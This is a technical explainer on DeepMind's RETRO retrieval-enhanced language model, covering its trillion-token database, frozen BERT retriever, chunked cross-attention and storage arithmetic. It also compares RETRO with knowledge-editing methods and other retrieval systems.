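# RETRO: keeping facts in a searchable text database instead of in a language model's weights

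## Facts in weights and facts in text

RETRO, short for Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer, is a language model that the AI company DeepMind published in December 2021. An ordinary language model relies on what it learned in training, which is stored in numbers called weights. RETRO also searches a large database of text while it writes, and uses the passages it finds to predict the next words. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) presented it in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* as a way to give a model more memory without making it much larger. If RETRO's facts are stored in the database, a person should be able to correct a fact, delete it or find its source by working with the text. Experiments are needed to establish whether the facts are stored there.

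### How a language model predicts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, use the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", after which GPT reliably predicts "Seattle". To write a longer text, the program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the single steps:

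$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The **weights**, or parameters, are the numbers that turn the input into these probabilities. A toy model that computes $y = wx$ has one weight, $w$; with $w = 2$, it turns 3 into 6. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data, and the weights stay fixed afterwards. The largest RETRO model has about 7.5 billion weights.

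An **embedding** is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a piece of text, arranged so that similar texts lie close together. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote", which have nearly the same likely next words, so a good embedding puts them near each other. **Nearest-neighbour search** finds the stored vectors closest to a given one. If the query is (1, 2) and the store holds (1, 3) and (4, 6), the squared distances are 1 and 25, so the search returns (1, 3). Comparing the query with every entry would be too slow with billions of entries, so search libraries group the vectors into clusters and look only in the closest ones, which can miss the true nearest neighbour.

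RETRO and nearly all the models discussed here are transformers, networks that keep one vector per token and revise it layer by layer. **Attention** is the step that lets one token's vector draw on the others. Suppose "it" scores 2 against "Needle" and 0 against "opened". A function called softmax turns the scores into shares, here 0.88 and 0.12, and the new vector for "it" draws on the two words in that proportion. **Cross-attention** does the same across two texts: a model writing about the Space Needle can draw on the word "Seattle" in a separate passage. In its simplest form, for a token vector $h$ and a matrix $Y$ with one row per token of the other text,

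$$\mathrm{CA}(h, Y) = \mathrm{softmax}(YKQ^{\top}h)\,YV$$

where $K$, $Q$ and $V$ are matrices of weights. The part inside the softmax gives one score for each token of the other text, and $YV$ is the content that those scores mix. Transformers also contain feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector on its own.

Two measures of prediction recur in this literature. **Perplexity** is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gave to the tokens that actually came next, so lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Perplexity depends on how the text is split into tokens. If a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 1/128, its perplexity is 128 when the word is one token, but about 11 when the word is split into "Sea" (1/8) and "ttle" (1/16).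 **Bits-per-byte** avoids this problem by adding up the negative base-2 logarithms of the probabilities and dividing by the length of the text in bytes. With either split, "Seattle" takes 7 bits over 7 bytes, or 1.0 bits per byte. Borgeaud and colleagues prefer this measure for that reason.

### Why facts in weights are hard to handle

BERT, an earlier Google model, can fill the gap in "The ___ is the currency of the United Kingdom" with "pound", but its weights contain no readable entry for currencies. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) point out in *REALM* that it is difficult to determine what knowledge such a network stores and where. Capacity is also a problem. They cite results for T5, another Google model, on Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries with short answers. Making T5 about 50 times larger, from 223 million to 11.3 billion weights, raised its score only from 27.0%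 to 34.5%.

The usual names for these two ways of storing facts come from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020). In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, they call the weights of a text generator its *parametric memory* and a searchable store of documents its *non-parametric memory*. A model cannot easily revise or expand its parametric memory, or show where an answer came from. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) still gives expensive updates and untraceable provenance as the reasons for adding retrieval. Large models can also reproduce parts of their training text word for word, but the weights contain no separate entry for that text to inspect or delete. One can retrain without the text, but for a large model that is far too expensive to do routinely.

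Some researchers therefore edit the weights directly. Meng, Bau and colleagues first looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact. They scrambled the subject of a prompt so that the answer went wrong, then restored internal states one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Middle feed-forward layers, at the last token of the subject's name, turned out to matter most. Their editor, ROME, treats one weight matrix $W$ in such a layer as a lookup table from subjects (keys) to properties (values). To move the Space Needle to Paris, it computes a key $k_*$ for the subject, finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and sets

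$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

so that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. Here $C$ summarises the keys already in use, which keeps interference with other facts low, and $\Lambda$ is proportional to the gap between the new value and the old output. On rephrased prompts the new answer beat the old one 96% of the time. ROME handles one fact at a time, though, and in one direction only: "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" needs an edit of its own. Its successor MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, spreads a whole batch of edits over several layers. After 10,000 edits to the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J, the model gave the new answer in 96.7% of cases, against 21.0% when ROME made the same edits one by one.

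The side effects appear as edits accumulate. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that models edited with ROME or MEMIT gradually lose earlier edits and general skills, then collapse. With ROME, models collapsed after 100 to 1,000 edits, and a single edit could trigger the collapse. The damage depends a good deal on the method. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), ROME failed within 25 edits, while MEMIT held up throughout the same kind of test. Newer editors last longer. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, report that UltraEdit and RLEdit were highly resilient in runs of 20,000 edits. AlphaEdit, also designed for long runs, outlasts its rivals too, but *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026)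 finds that the model's general abilities still eventually break down.

Lenient tests had also inflated the early results. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported that earlier evaluations fed the model the correct answer as it generated, and cut off its output at the length of that answer. Under ordinary question answering, average success fell from about 96% to 38.5%. Some very weak methods lowered that average, while ROME and MEMIT scored 58.5% and 55.2% on Llama-2-7b-chat. But after 1,000 successive edits, the average fell to roughly 10%.

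*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) also showed that edits often fail to carry over to related facts that should change with them. For example, a model edited to treat someone as a citizen of Japan may still fail to name the capital of that person's country. This weakness may be fixable. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) traces it to how editing methods write the fact, and reports a method whose new facts combine with others more often than the model's original ones do. The case against editing is therefore weaker than it was in 2024, but even a perfect edit leaves no document that a reader could check.

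### Systems that looked things up before RETRO

The other approach is to keep facts in text and give the model access to it. Early systems of this kind differ mainly in what they retrieve and where they feed it into the model.

kNN-LM, by Khandelwal and colleagues, retrieves single tokens. It takes a finished language model and runs it over a collection of text, storing at every position the embedding of the preceding words together with the token that followed. When the model later has to predict a token, the system finds the most similar stored contexts and turns their next tokens into a second probability distribution, in which closer contexts count for more. It then mixes the two:

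$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)$$

If the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.2, the neighbours give it 0.8, and the neighbours' weight $\lambda$ is 0.25, the result is 0.35. With a store built from the same 103 million tokens of Wikipedia that the model had trained on, perplexity fell from 18.65 to 16.12. A model trained on 100 million tokens and given a store of about 3 billion reached 13.73, while the same design trained on all 3 billion reached only 15.17. At least for predicting Wikipedia, retrieving from the larger body of text worked better than training on it. The limitation is that the retrieved text only changes the final probabilities and never passes through the network, so the model cannot process what it says.

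REALM, the system of Guu and colleagues, retrieves whole passages from a store of about 13 million and joins the text of each one to the network's input before predicting. It also trains its retriever. Training raises a passage's score when the passage makes the correct answer more likely than the retrieved passages do on average, and lowers it when the passage does worse. Every training step changes the component that computes the embeddings, so the stored vectors go out of date, and REALM has to re-embed the entire store about every 500 steps. When Guu and colleagues re-embedded it 30 times less often, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 38.2% to 28.7%. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023) notes that this procedure quickly becomes impractical for a collection of trillions of tokens.

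Lewis and colleagues avoided most of that computation in RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) by keeping the document embeddings fixed and training only the generator and the part that embeds the question. RAG searches 21 million passages of 100 words, joins each retrieved passage to the question, and combines the resulting predictions. The passage store is separate, so one can replace it without retraining. *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) introduced Fusion-in-Decoder, which encodes up to 100 passages separately, each alongside the question. The computation for encoding therefore grows in proportion to the number of passages and not with its square. The part of the model that writes the answer then attends to all the passages together. On Natural Questions, RAG scored 44.5% and Fusion-in-Decoder 51.4%, both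 with far fewer weights than the largest T5.

Both systems retrieve once per question. That suits short answers, but a long text changes subject, and passages that fit its opening may be useless a page later. The databases were also small compared with language-model training sets. Borgeaud and colleagues report that earlier systems of this kind searched less than 3 billion tokens, the size of English Wikipedia.

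### What RETRO set out to do

Borgeaud and colleagues note that extra weights help a language model in two ways, by adding computation for every token and by adding room to memorise the training data. In an ordinary transformer the two increase together, so a model that stores more facts also does more arithmetic for every word it writes. RETRO is an attempt to separate them by putting the added memory in a database of up to 1.75 trillion tokens, which the model consults repeatedly as it writes.

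The paper's main goal was better prediction, but it also cautiously claims three practical benefits. These claims are strongest if the facts in question are no longer in the weights. The design does not ensure this, because RETRO trains on the same text collection that it searches.

Changing the database "may be sufficient" to keep a model's facts current, and would take orders of magnitude fewer resources than retraining. An operator could also remove private or toxic text from the database after training. However, Borgeaud and colleagues concede that retrieval also makes the privacy problem worse, because the model can copy directly from the text it retrieves, and that guaranteeing privacy would require a special form of training to keep private information out of the weights. The passages behind each prediction are ordinary text, so a person could read them to trace a statement to its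 source, or alter them and see whether the output changes.

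## The database and the frozen retriever

RETRO's database comes from MassiveText, a multilingual DeepMind collection of about 5 trillion tokens in 1.8 billion documents. Borgeaud and colleagues also train the model on samples from MassiveText. Books make up more than two thirds of the tokens, so the database used for evaluation includes only 4% of the books.

| Source | MassiveText (billions of tokens) | Share of training text | Evaluation database (billions of tokens) |
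|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 978 | 55% | 978 |
| Books | 3,424 | 25% | about 137 |
| News | 237 | 10% | 237 |
| GitHub (code) | 375 | 5% | 375 |
| Wikipedia | 13 | 5% | 13 |

The last column adds up to 1.74 trillion tokens, though the paper gives the total as 1.75 trillion in one place and 1.79 trillion in another. During training, the model searches a smaller database of 600 billion tokens, with the sources in the same proportions as in the training text.

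The models train on 419 billion tokens and search a database of 600 billion tokens during training. Even if the two did not overlap, at least 700 billion tokens of the evaluation database would be new to the trained model, so a fact that occurs only in that new text cannot be in the weights.

A database this large is likely to contain copies of the test texts. Borgeaud and colleagues therefore removed any training document that scored 0.8 or more for similarity to a test document. To get the score, they divided the number of 13-grams (runs of 13 consecutive tokens) that the two documents share by the number of distinct 13-grams in the two combined. This threshold is lenient. If two documents each have 100 distinct 13-grams and share 80, the score is 80/120, or 0.67, and the near-copy stays. In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues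 (2024) built MassiveDS, an open database of 1.4 trillion tokens. They found that catching near-identical documents took a second rule, which removes anything that shares a run of 32 tokens with the test text.

### Keys and values

Each entry in the database pairs a key, which is the vector that the search compares, with a value, which is text. A program cuts every document into chunks of 64 tokens, roughly 50 words. The value holds one chunk, the neighbour $N$, followed by the next chunk of the same document, the continuation $F$. The continuation in one entry is therefore the neighbour in the next, so anyone who deletes a passage has to remove it from both.

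The continuation $F$ is more useful than the neighbour $N$. If the model has just written something like $N$, $F$ shows how another author continued. Borgeaud and colleagues tested this with a small RETRO model on C4, a collection of web pages. Without retrieval, the model scored 0.987 bits per byte. Neighbours alone lowered this to 0.950, continuations alone to 0.895, and both together to 0.822. The joint gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains, perhaps because the neighbour shows how well a passage matches, and so how useful its continuation is likely to be.

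To compute a key, BERT reads the neighbour and produces one vector per token, and the program averages these 64 vectors into one. The continuation plays no part in the key. The same procedure turns a chunk $C$ of new text into a query, and the search looks for the entries with the smallest squared distance to it:

$$d(C, N) = \lVert \mathrm{BERT}(C) - \mathrm{BERT}(N) \rVert_2^2$$

The vectors are used only to find entries. RETRO's own network receives the text in the values, not the keys, so any other search component could supply the passages.

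### Searching 28 billion keys

When RETRO generates text, the program computes the query at the end of each chunk and fetches the nearest entries. RETRO then uses their text when generating the next chunk. In training, the program fetches two entries per chunk. The search uses SCaNN, a Google library. In *RETRO*, their slides for a 2022 conference talk, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues describe the method as a combination of quantisation and tree search. Quantisation replaces each vector with a short code that approximates it, so comparisons take less computation. Tree search sorts the vectors into clusters at several levels.

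This method's search time grows with the logarithm of the number of entries. The full database has 28 billion entries, nearly 500 times as many as Wikipedia's roughly 60 million, but searching it takes only about a third longer. Borgeaud and colleagues report 10 milliseconds per query on the full database. Each query covers 64 tokens, so retrieval adds about 0.16 milliseconds per token.

Search times in other groups' work varied widely with the set-up. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, a replication led by researchers at the chip company NVIDIA, used the Faiss library to search 5.3 billion chunks. Its index groups the keys into 4.2 million clusters of about 1,300 each, compresses every key to a 64-bit code and fits into less than 400 gigabytes of memory. Queries took an average of 4 milliseconds each when the system handled many at once, but a query sent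 alone, as a single user's would be, took about 100 milliseconds. *RETRO-LI* (Rashiti, Karunaratne and colleagues, 2024), a small version of RETRO from IBM, took 0.9 seconds on one graphics processor to search just 45 million entries for 16 chunks at once.

During training, the program discards every neighbour that comes from the same document as the training text. The training text is also in the database, so without this rule the closest match to a chunk would often be the chunk itself, and its continuation would be exactly the text that the model has to predict. Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, use the same filter in their reimplementation. The filter does not remove copies of the passage on other web pages.

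### The storage arithmetic

Indexing chunks instead of single tokens makes a database of this size possible. At 64 tokens per chunk, 1.79 trillion tokens need 28 billion keys. The whole database takes 93 terabytes, or about 3,300 bytes per entry. That is roughly the space for a vector of 768 four-byte numbers, the length the standard BERT model produces, plus 64 four-byte token IDs.

kNN-LM needs a vector of 1,024 numbers for every token. For the 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia this comes to about 15 terabytes, against 215 gigabytes for RETRO's index of the same text. A kNN-LM store for 1.79 trillion tokens would be some 450 times larger again, at about 6.7 petabytes.

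Even 93 terabytes is far more than one computer can hold in memory, and most of it is vectors. Later systems reduce this by compressing the vectors and using longer passages. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) splits 380 billion words into 1.9 billion passages of 256 words. The full vectors take 5.4 terabytes, but a compressed index needs only 456 gigabytes of memory. Compression makes the search less accurate, so the system first uses the compressed vectors to find between 100 and 1,000 candidates, then ranks those again with full vectors from disk. *DS SERVE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of the index on disk, which lets one machine with about 200 gigabytes of memory search the same collection in under a second per query.

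RETRO's database still has about 14 times as many keys as that. MassiveDS is closer in size, and Lyu and colleagues say it needs over 12 terabytes of memory to keep a search from taking several minutes. DeepMind did not release RETRO's database, so the replications all search smaller collections of their own.

### Why the retriever is frozen

The BERT model that computes the keys never changes while RETRO trains. If it did, the stored keys would go out of date, as they do in REALM. Refreshing them is practical when the store is small. *Atlas* (2022), which describes another model with a trainable retriever, estimates that re-embedding 37 million documents every 1,000 steps adds about 30% to the computation needed for training.

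RETRO's database is far larger than REALM's. The largest RETRO model trains for 200,000 steps, each on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Re-embedding the 600-billion-token training database every 500 steps, as REALM does, would run 240 trillion tokens through BERT over 400 rounds, more than 500 times the amount of text that RETRO itself trains on. BERT is much smaller than the largest RETRO and would only process the text, not train on it, but by a rough estimate the re-embedding would still take more compute than the training.

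A frozen retriever also returns the same neighbours for a training chunk throughout training, so Borgeaud and colleagues could run all the searches beforehand and save the results with the training data. Searching during training would have been too slow. The searches for the NVIDIA replication were also run beforehand. At 4 milliseconds per chunk, searching for all 5.3 billion of its chunks would take one machine about 245 days, but several machines can share the work, and models of every size can reuse the results. With the neighbours already found, training RETRO took between 12% and 26% more processor time than training an ordinary model of similar size.

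The main benefit for anyone hoping to manage facts as text is that the database is separate from the model. To add an article, an operator splits it into chunks, runs BERT on each and stores the results. To remove one, the operator deletes its entries. Neither step changes any weights, and the keys of all other entries remain valid. Rashiti and colleagues attached seven new databases, ranging from BBC news to legal contracts, to a trained model without any further training. Changing the database may not change what the model writes, however, partly because the same fact may appear in many entries.

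The separation has a limit, because replacing the retriever means recomputing every key. Shao and colleagues ran their full study with a single retriever for that reason.

### What freezing costs

Searching with BERT's keys finds related text. Borgeaud and colleagues checked this by retrieving only from Wikipedia and counting the links between the source article and each neighbour's article. The neighbours were typically two or three links away, while random articles were more than five links apart. Neighbours that matched more closely in the search also tended to be fewer links away. This is good evidence that the neighbours are on related subjects, but it does not show that they contain the facts needed to predict the next chunk.

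One of the paper's examples, which follows RETRO through a Wikipedia article on the 2021 novel *Great Circle*, illustrates the gap. For the opening, both neighbours came from versions of an article on a different novel, *The Dutch House*. For the passage on the book's reception, the neighbours described how critics had received other books and mentioned *Publishers Weekly*. The *Great Circle* article then mentioned *Publishers Weekly* too, and RETRO predicted the name much better with retrieval than without. The retrieved text had supplied a convention of Wikipedia articles about novels rather than a fact about this one. However, the article was written after DeepMind had built the database, which may have held little about the book. The two neighbours for the opening were also nearly identical, so half of the retrieved text was redundant. DS SERVE has an optional setting to reduce such repetition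 by lowering the scores of passages that resemble those already chosen.

BERT was trained to fill gaps in text, not to rank passages by usefulness. Sentence-BERT is a variant trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. Norlund and colleagues chose it mainly because it is smaller and its shorter vectors save disk space. Rashiti and colleagues compared the two directly by training small models on Wikipedia text with 2, 3, 5, 7 or 10 neighbours per chunk. Sentence-BERT gave lower perplexity in four of the five settings, for instance 22.6 against 44.9 with 3 neighbours. In those four settings, the model did worse with BERT's neighbours than with no retrieval, which scored 32.1. With 5 neighbours, BERT gave the lower perplexity, at 28.9 against 35.1 for Sentence-BERT.

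These numbers are noisy, since each is an average of three runs and some runs got stuck before training had finished. The databases were also tiny compared with RETRO's. Rashiti and colleagues point out that missing the best match matters more in a sparse collection, where the next best may be much worse. A database of 28 billion entries usually contains other good matches, which may be why plain BERT was adequate for DeepMind.

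A retriever trained for search can still be improved on. Shao and colleagues used one called Contriever to fetch 500 passages per question, then had a slower model rerank them by reading each one together with the question. This improved the answers on two question-answering benchmarks. Ranking the passages using the correct answers helped even more, so useful passages were in the database but too far down the list.

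RETRO searches with the chunk it has just finished, which can be a poor query for the next one. Suppose a chunk about the 1962 World's Fair in Seattle ends with "The architects of the Space Needle were". The useful passage would give their names, but the query is an average over all 64 tokens, most of which concern the fair. The neighbours then stay the same for the whole next chunk, even if the text changes subject. The NVIDIA replication lets the user search more often, up to once per token, which keeps the neighbours current but multiplies the number of searches. For Natural Questions, Borgeaud and colleagues gave RETRO passages from DPR, a retriever trained to match questions with the passages that answer them, instead of BERT's neighbours.

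Finally, training cannot improve the search. If a neighbour is useless, RETRO can learn to ignore it, but the same query will return it again. Guu and colleagues had found with REALM that training the retriever and training the rest of the model each helped, and that doing both worked best. *A Fresh Take on Stale Embeddings* (2024) describes a method that trains the retriever for question answering with a store of 28 million passages. It uses a small extra network to correct the outdated embeddings, which avoids re-embedding all the passages 40 times. The method beat a frozen retriever by 4 to 10 points. It is unknown how much of that gap would remain with a store a thousand times larger and running text instead of questions.

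As a compromise, RAG trains only the query side of the search. *Atlas* notes that this removes the need to refresh the index. RETRO could in principle do the same, but the neighbours of each chunk would then change during training, so RETRO could no longer compute them in advance.

A newer approach leaves the search engine unchanged and trains the model to write better queries. *Search From the Start* (Ponkshe, Je and colleagues, 2026) adds search queries to ordinary training documents where outside information would help, followed by the text each query returns. The model learns to predict the documents and the queries, but not the returned text. It can therefore search for specific information, whereas RETRO submits its last 64 tokens as the query. On knowledge-intensive questions, a model with 1.4 billion weights trained this way matched or beat a conventionally trained one with 3.3 billion,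 even though the larger model also received search results. The source of the text can still be replaced after training. The model was trained with a fixed index that matches words, and switching to a commercial web search engine afterwards improved its answers. However, in the Wikipedia experiments, the queries and results added 4.3 billion tokens to 4.0 billion tokens of articles, more than doubling the text the model had to process in training.

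## How retrieved text enters the prediction

Each search gives RETRO two passages of plain text for the chunk it has just finished. Each passage is 128 tokens long and consists of a neighbour and its continuation. The network turns these tokens into vectors and uses the vectors to predict the next 64 tokens.

### What each token may depend on

RETRO handles text in sequences of $n = 2{,}048$ tokens, which divide into $l = 32$ chunks of $m = 64$. Let $C_u$ be chunk number $u$, and $\mathrm{Ret}(C_u)$ the passages that the search returns for it. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to raise the log-probability of each training sequence $X$:

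$$L(X \mid \theta, \mathcal{D}) = \sum_{u=1}^{l} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell_\theta\big(x_{(u-1)m+i} \,\big|\, (x_j)_{j<(u-1)m+i},\ (\mathrm{Ret}_{\mathcal{D}}(C_{u'}))_{u'<u}\big)$$

Here $\ell_\theta$ is the log-probability of a single token, $(u-1)m+i$ is the position of the $i$-th token of chunk $u$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the database. As in any language model, each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, but in RETRO it also depends on the passages retrieved for all earlier chunks. In Norlund and colleagues' more compact notation, token $t$ lies in chunk $c(t) = \lceil t/m \rceil$ and may depend on the passages for chunks 1 to $c(t) - 1$. Token 150, for example, lies in chunk 3, so its probability depends on the first 149 tokens and on the passages for chunks 1 and 2. RETRO predicts tokens in the first chunk without any retrieved passages.

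RETRO cannot use the passages retrieved for chunk 3 when it predicts token 150, because the query for that search includes token 150 and the tokens after it. In training, the search would return text that resembles the tokens RETRO is supposed to predict. When RETRO writes new text, those tokens do not exist yet. This restriction lets RETRO generate text one token at a time, as usual, and lets Borgeaud and colleagues compare its scores directly with those of ordinary language models.

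The formula includes both the database and the weights $\theta$, so replacing the database can change every probability after the first chunk without changing the weights.

### Two kinds of layer

The main network is a transformer with 12 to 32 layers, depending on the model's size. Its token vectors together form a matrix $H$. An ordinary layer applies self-attention, through which each position draws on itself and earlier positions, and then a feed-forward step. A RETRO layer inserts chunked cross-attention (CCA) between the two:

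$$\mathrm{LM}(H) = \mathrm{FFW}(\mathrm{ATTN}(H))$$

$$\mathrm{RETRO}(H, E) = \mathrm{FFW}(\mathrm{CCA}(\mathrm{ATTN}(H), E))$$

$E$ contains the retrieved passages in vector form. Each operation adds its result to the existing vectors instead of replacing them, so removing the CCA steps leaves a working ordinary transformer. Norlund and colleagues remove them to run RETRO[OFF], the same model without retrieval.

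Every third layer is a RETRO layer. In the smallest model these are layers 6, 9 and 12. According to the paper's description, the pattern starts at layer 6 in every model, but according to its list of training settings, it starts at layer 9 in the two larger models.

Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025) point out in *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency* that this design lets retrieved text inform the output without becoming part of the sequence the model is writing. This saves a great deal of computation. The passages for the first 31 chunks contain 7,936 tokens. Placing them in the main sequence, much as REALM joins passages to its input, would make it nearly five times as long and require about 24 times as many comparisons in self-attention. A RETRO layer instead compares each position with just 256 retrieved tokens.

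### The neighbour encoder

A second, much smaller transformer, the encoder, converts the passages into vectors of 896 numbers. It has two layers and about 19 million weights. Borgeaud and colleagues use the same size of encoder for every RETRO model, so it is only about 0.25% of the weights in the largest. Retrieved text thus gets far less processing than the model's own text, which in the largest model passes through 32 layers with vectors of 4,096 numbers.

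The encoder is bidirectional, so each token in a passage can draw on the tokens after it as well as those before it. The main network cannot be bidirectional because that would reveal the words it has to predict, but the retrieved passages are already complete. The encoder processes each passage separately to save computation, as Fusion-in-Decoder does. As a result, only the main network can compare passages, for example when they contradict each other.

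The encoder also takes in the chunk that triggered the search. In its first layer, each retrieved token draws on the main network's vectors for that chunk through cross-attention:

$$E_u^j = \mathrm{Encoder}(\mathrm{Ret}(C_u)^j, H_u)$$

where $j$ numbers the passages and $H_u$ holds the vectors for chunk $C_u$. The same stored passage therefore gets different vectors depending on what the model has just written. After a chunk about architecture, the vectors for a passage on the Space Needle could emphasise its designers, and after a chunk about tourism its opening hours.

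The vectors $H_u$ come from the first RETRO layer, after its self-attention and before its cross-attention. For this reason, NVIDIA's documentation page for its RETRO code, *core.models.retro.decoder_attention*, describes the encoder and the main network as "computationally intertwined". The program builds the encoder inside the first RETRO layer, runs it there once, and reuses its output in later layers. No retrieved text has entered the main network when the encoder runs, so each passage's vectors depend on that passage and the text so far, but not on any earlier passages. The program can therefore encode all the passages for a training sequence in parallel.

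*Decoupled Context Processing for Context Augmented Language Modeling* (2022) describes a system that encodes every stored passage ahead of time, without seeing the model's input, and then looks up the finished vectors when it needs them. This would be hard at RETRO's scale, because storing 128 vectors of 896 four-byte numbers for each of 28 billion entries would take about 13 petabytes, while the actual database takes 93 terabytes. The vectors would also go out of date whenever someone retrained the encoder. RETRO instead stores text and encodes it on demand, so an operator who corrects a passage only has to update the text and its search key.

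### Chunked cross-attention

Chunked cross-attention applies the cross-attention function $\mathrm{CA}(h, Y)$ from the first section, with a rule for which passages each position reads. For chunk $u$ and $i$ from 1 to $m$,

$$\mathrm{CCA}(H, E)_{um+i-1} = \mathrm{CA}(h_{um+i-1}, E_u)$$

With $m = 64$ and $u = 1$, the positions run from 64 to 127, covering the last token of chunk 1 and the first 63 tokens of chunk 2. The block starts one token before the chunk boundary because RETRO uses the vector at each position to predict the next token. Positions 64 to 127 therefore predict tokens 65 to 128, which make up chunk 2. Without the offset, RETRO would have to predict the first token of every chunk without the most recently retrieved passages.

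Positions 1 to 63 come before the first search finishes, so CCA leaves their vectors unchanged. Only position 2,048 reads the passages for chunk 32, because the tokens those passages would help predict lie beyond the end of the sequence.

The offset matters when an answer is short. For question answering, Borgeaud and colleagues add padding (filler tokens) before the question so that the word "answer:" falls at the end of the first chunk. The last token of that chunk is the first position with access to the retrieved passages, so the model can use them to predict even the first token of the answer.

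Each position compares its vector with all 256 retrieved tokens, and a single softmax divides the attention among them, so more attention to one of the two passages leaves less for the other. The shares always add up to 1, even when both passages are useless. To ignore them, the network has to learn to give most of the attention to tokens whose content vectors are close to zero or cancel each other out.

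The scores also take account of position. RETRO assumes that a passage lines up with the chunk that retrieved it, as if both began at the same place. For position $i$ in the reading block and token $i'$ in the passage, the distance is

$$d(i, i') = i - i' + m - 1$$

Position 100 of a sequence is number 37 in the block that starts at 64, so its distance from passage token $i'$ is $37 - i' + 63 = 100 - i'$. Passage token 101, the 37th token of the continuation, is at distance −1. If the passage were an exact copy of the text, this would be the token that RETRO has to predict. The network converts each distance into a number and adds it to the attention score, so training can teach it to favour particular distances. This makes copying easy when the texts line up, but when the useful word is elsewhere in the passage, the network has to use the content of the vectors to find it.

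### A toy case with twelve tokens

Borgeaud and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a sequence of 12 tokens in three chunks of four, and two retrieved passages of five tokens for each chunk. Suppose, with invented words, that the sequence is "The Space Needle stands in Seattle, and it opened in 1962", where every word and the comma count as one token:

- Chunk 1 (tokens 1–4) is "The Space Needle stands". Its search returns "Space Needle, Seattle landmark" and "the tower in Seattle Center".
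- Chunk 2 (tokens 5–8) is "in Seattle, and". Its search returns "Seattle hosted the 1962 fair" and "in Seattle, Washington State".
- Chunk 3 (tokens 9–12) is "it opened in 1962". Its search returns two further passages.

The formula, with $m = 4$, gives the following pattern:

| Position | Token at that position | Reads directly | Predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The, Space, Needle | nothing | Space, Needle, stands |
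| 4 | stands | passages for chunk 1 | in |
| 5 | in | passages for chunk 1 | Seattle |
| 6–7 | Seattle, comma | passages for chunk 1 | comma, and |
| 8 | and | passages for chunk 2 | it |
| 9–10 | it, opened | passages for chunk 2 | opened, in |
| 11 | in | passages for chunk 2 | 1962 |
| 12 | 1962 | passages for chunk 3 | the token after the sequence |

At position 5, the network predicts "Seattle". It compares the vector for "in" with the ten retrieved tokens. If "Seattle" in the first passage scores 2 and the other nine tokens score 0, softmax gives it $e^2/(e^2+9)$, or 45% of the attention. In the real model, with 256 retrieved tokens, "Seattle" would get less than 3% if it scored 2 and the rest scored 0. It would need a score of about 5.3 to reach 45%.

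The sample code in the paper implements this pattern by shifting the sequence. In the toy case, the program drops positions 1 to 3 and adds three rows of zeros at the end to keep the length at twelve. It then cuts the sequence into three blocks: positions 4–7, positions 8–11, and position 12 with the three rows of zeros. Each block goes through cross-attention with one chunk's passages. The program then puts three rows of zeros in front of the results and removes the last three rows, so every result returns to its original position. The zeros at positions 1 to 3 add nothing to their vectors, as the rule for the start of a sequence requires.

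### Writing a text chunk by chunk

In training, the program already has the passages for all 32 chunks and processes the whole sequence at once. When RETRO writes, it has to alternate between searching and predicting. Borgeaud and colleagues set out the cycle in their slides. Starting from a prompt of exactly 64 tokens, it runs as follows:

1. BERT converts the 64 tokens into a query, and the search returns the nearest entries.
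2. The main network processes the prompt up to the self-attention of the first RETRO layer. The encoder combines the resulting vectors with the text of the passages to produce $E_1$.
3. Position 64 reads $E_1$ in each RETRO layer, and the network outputs probabilities for token 65.
4. The program picks a token and appends it. Position 65 then reads the same $E_1$ to predict token 66, and so on up to token 128.
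5. Chunk 2 is now complete, and its 64 tokens become the next query.

Extending this prompt to 2,048 tokens takes 31 searches. At 10 milliseconds each, they add about a third of a second. The number of searches grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the computation for self-attention grows with the square of the length, as in any transformer.

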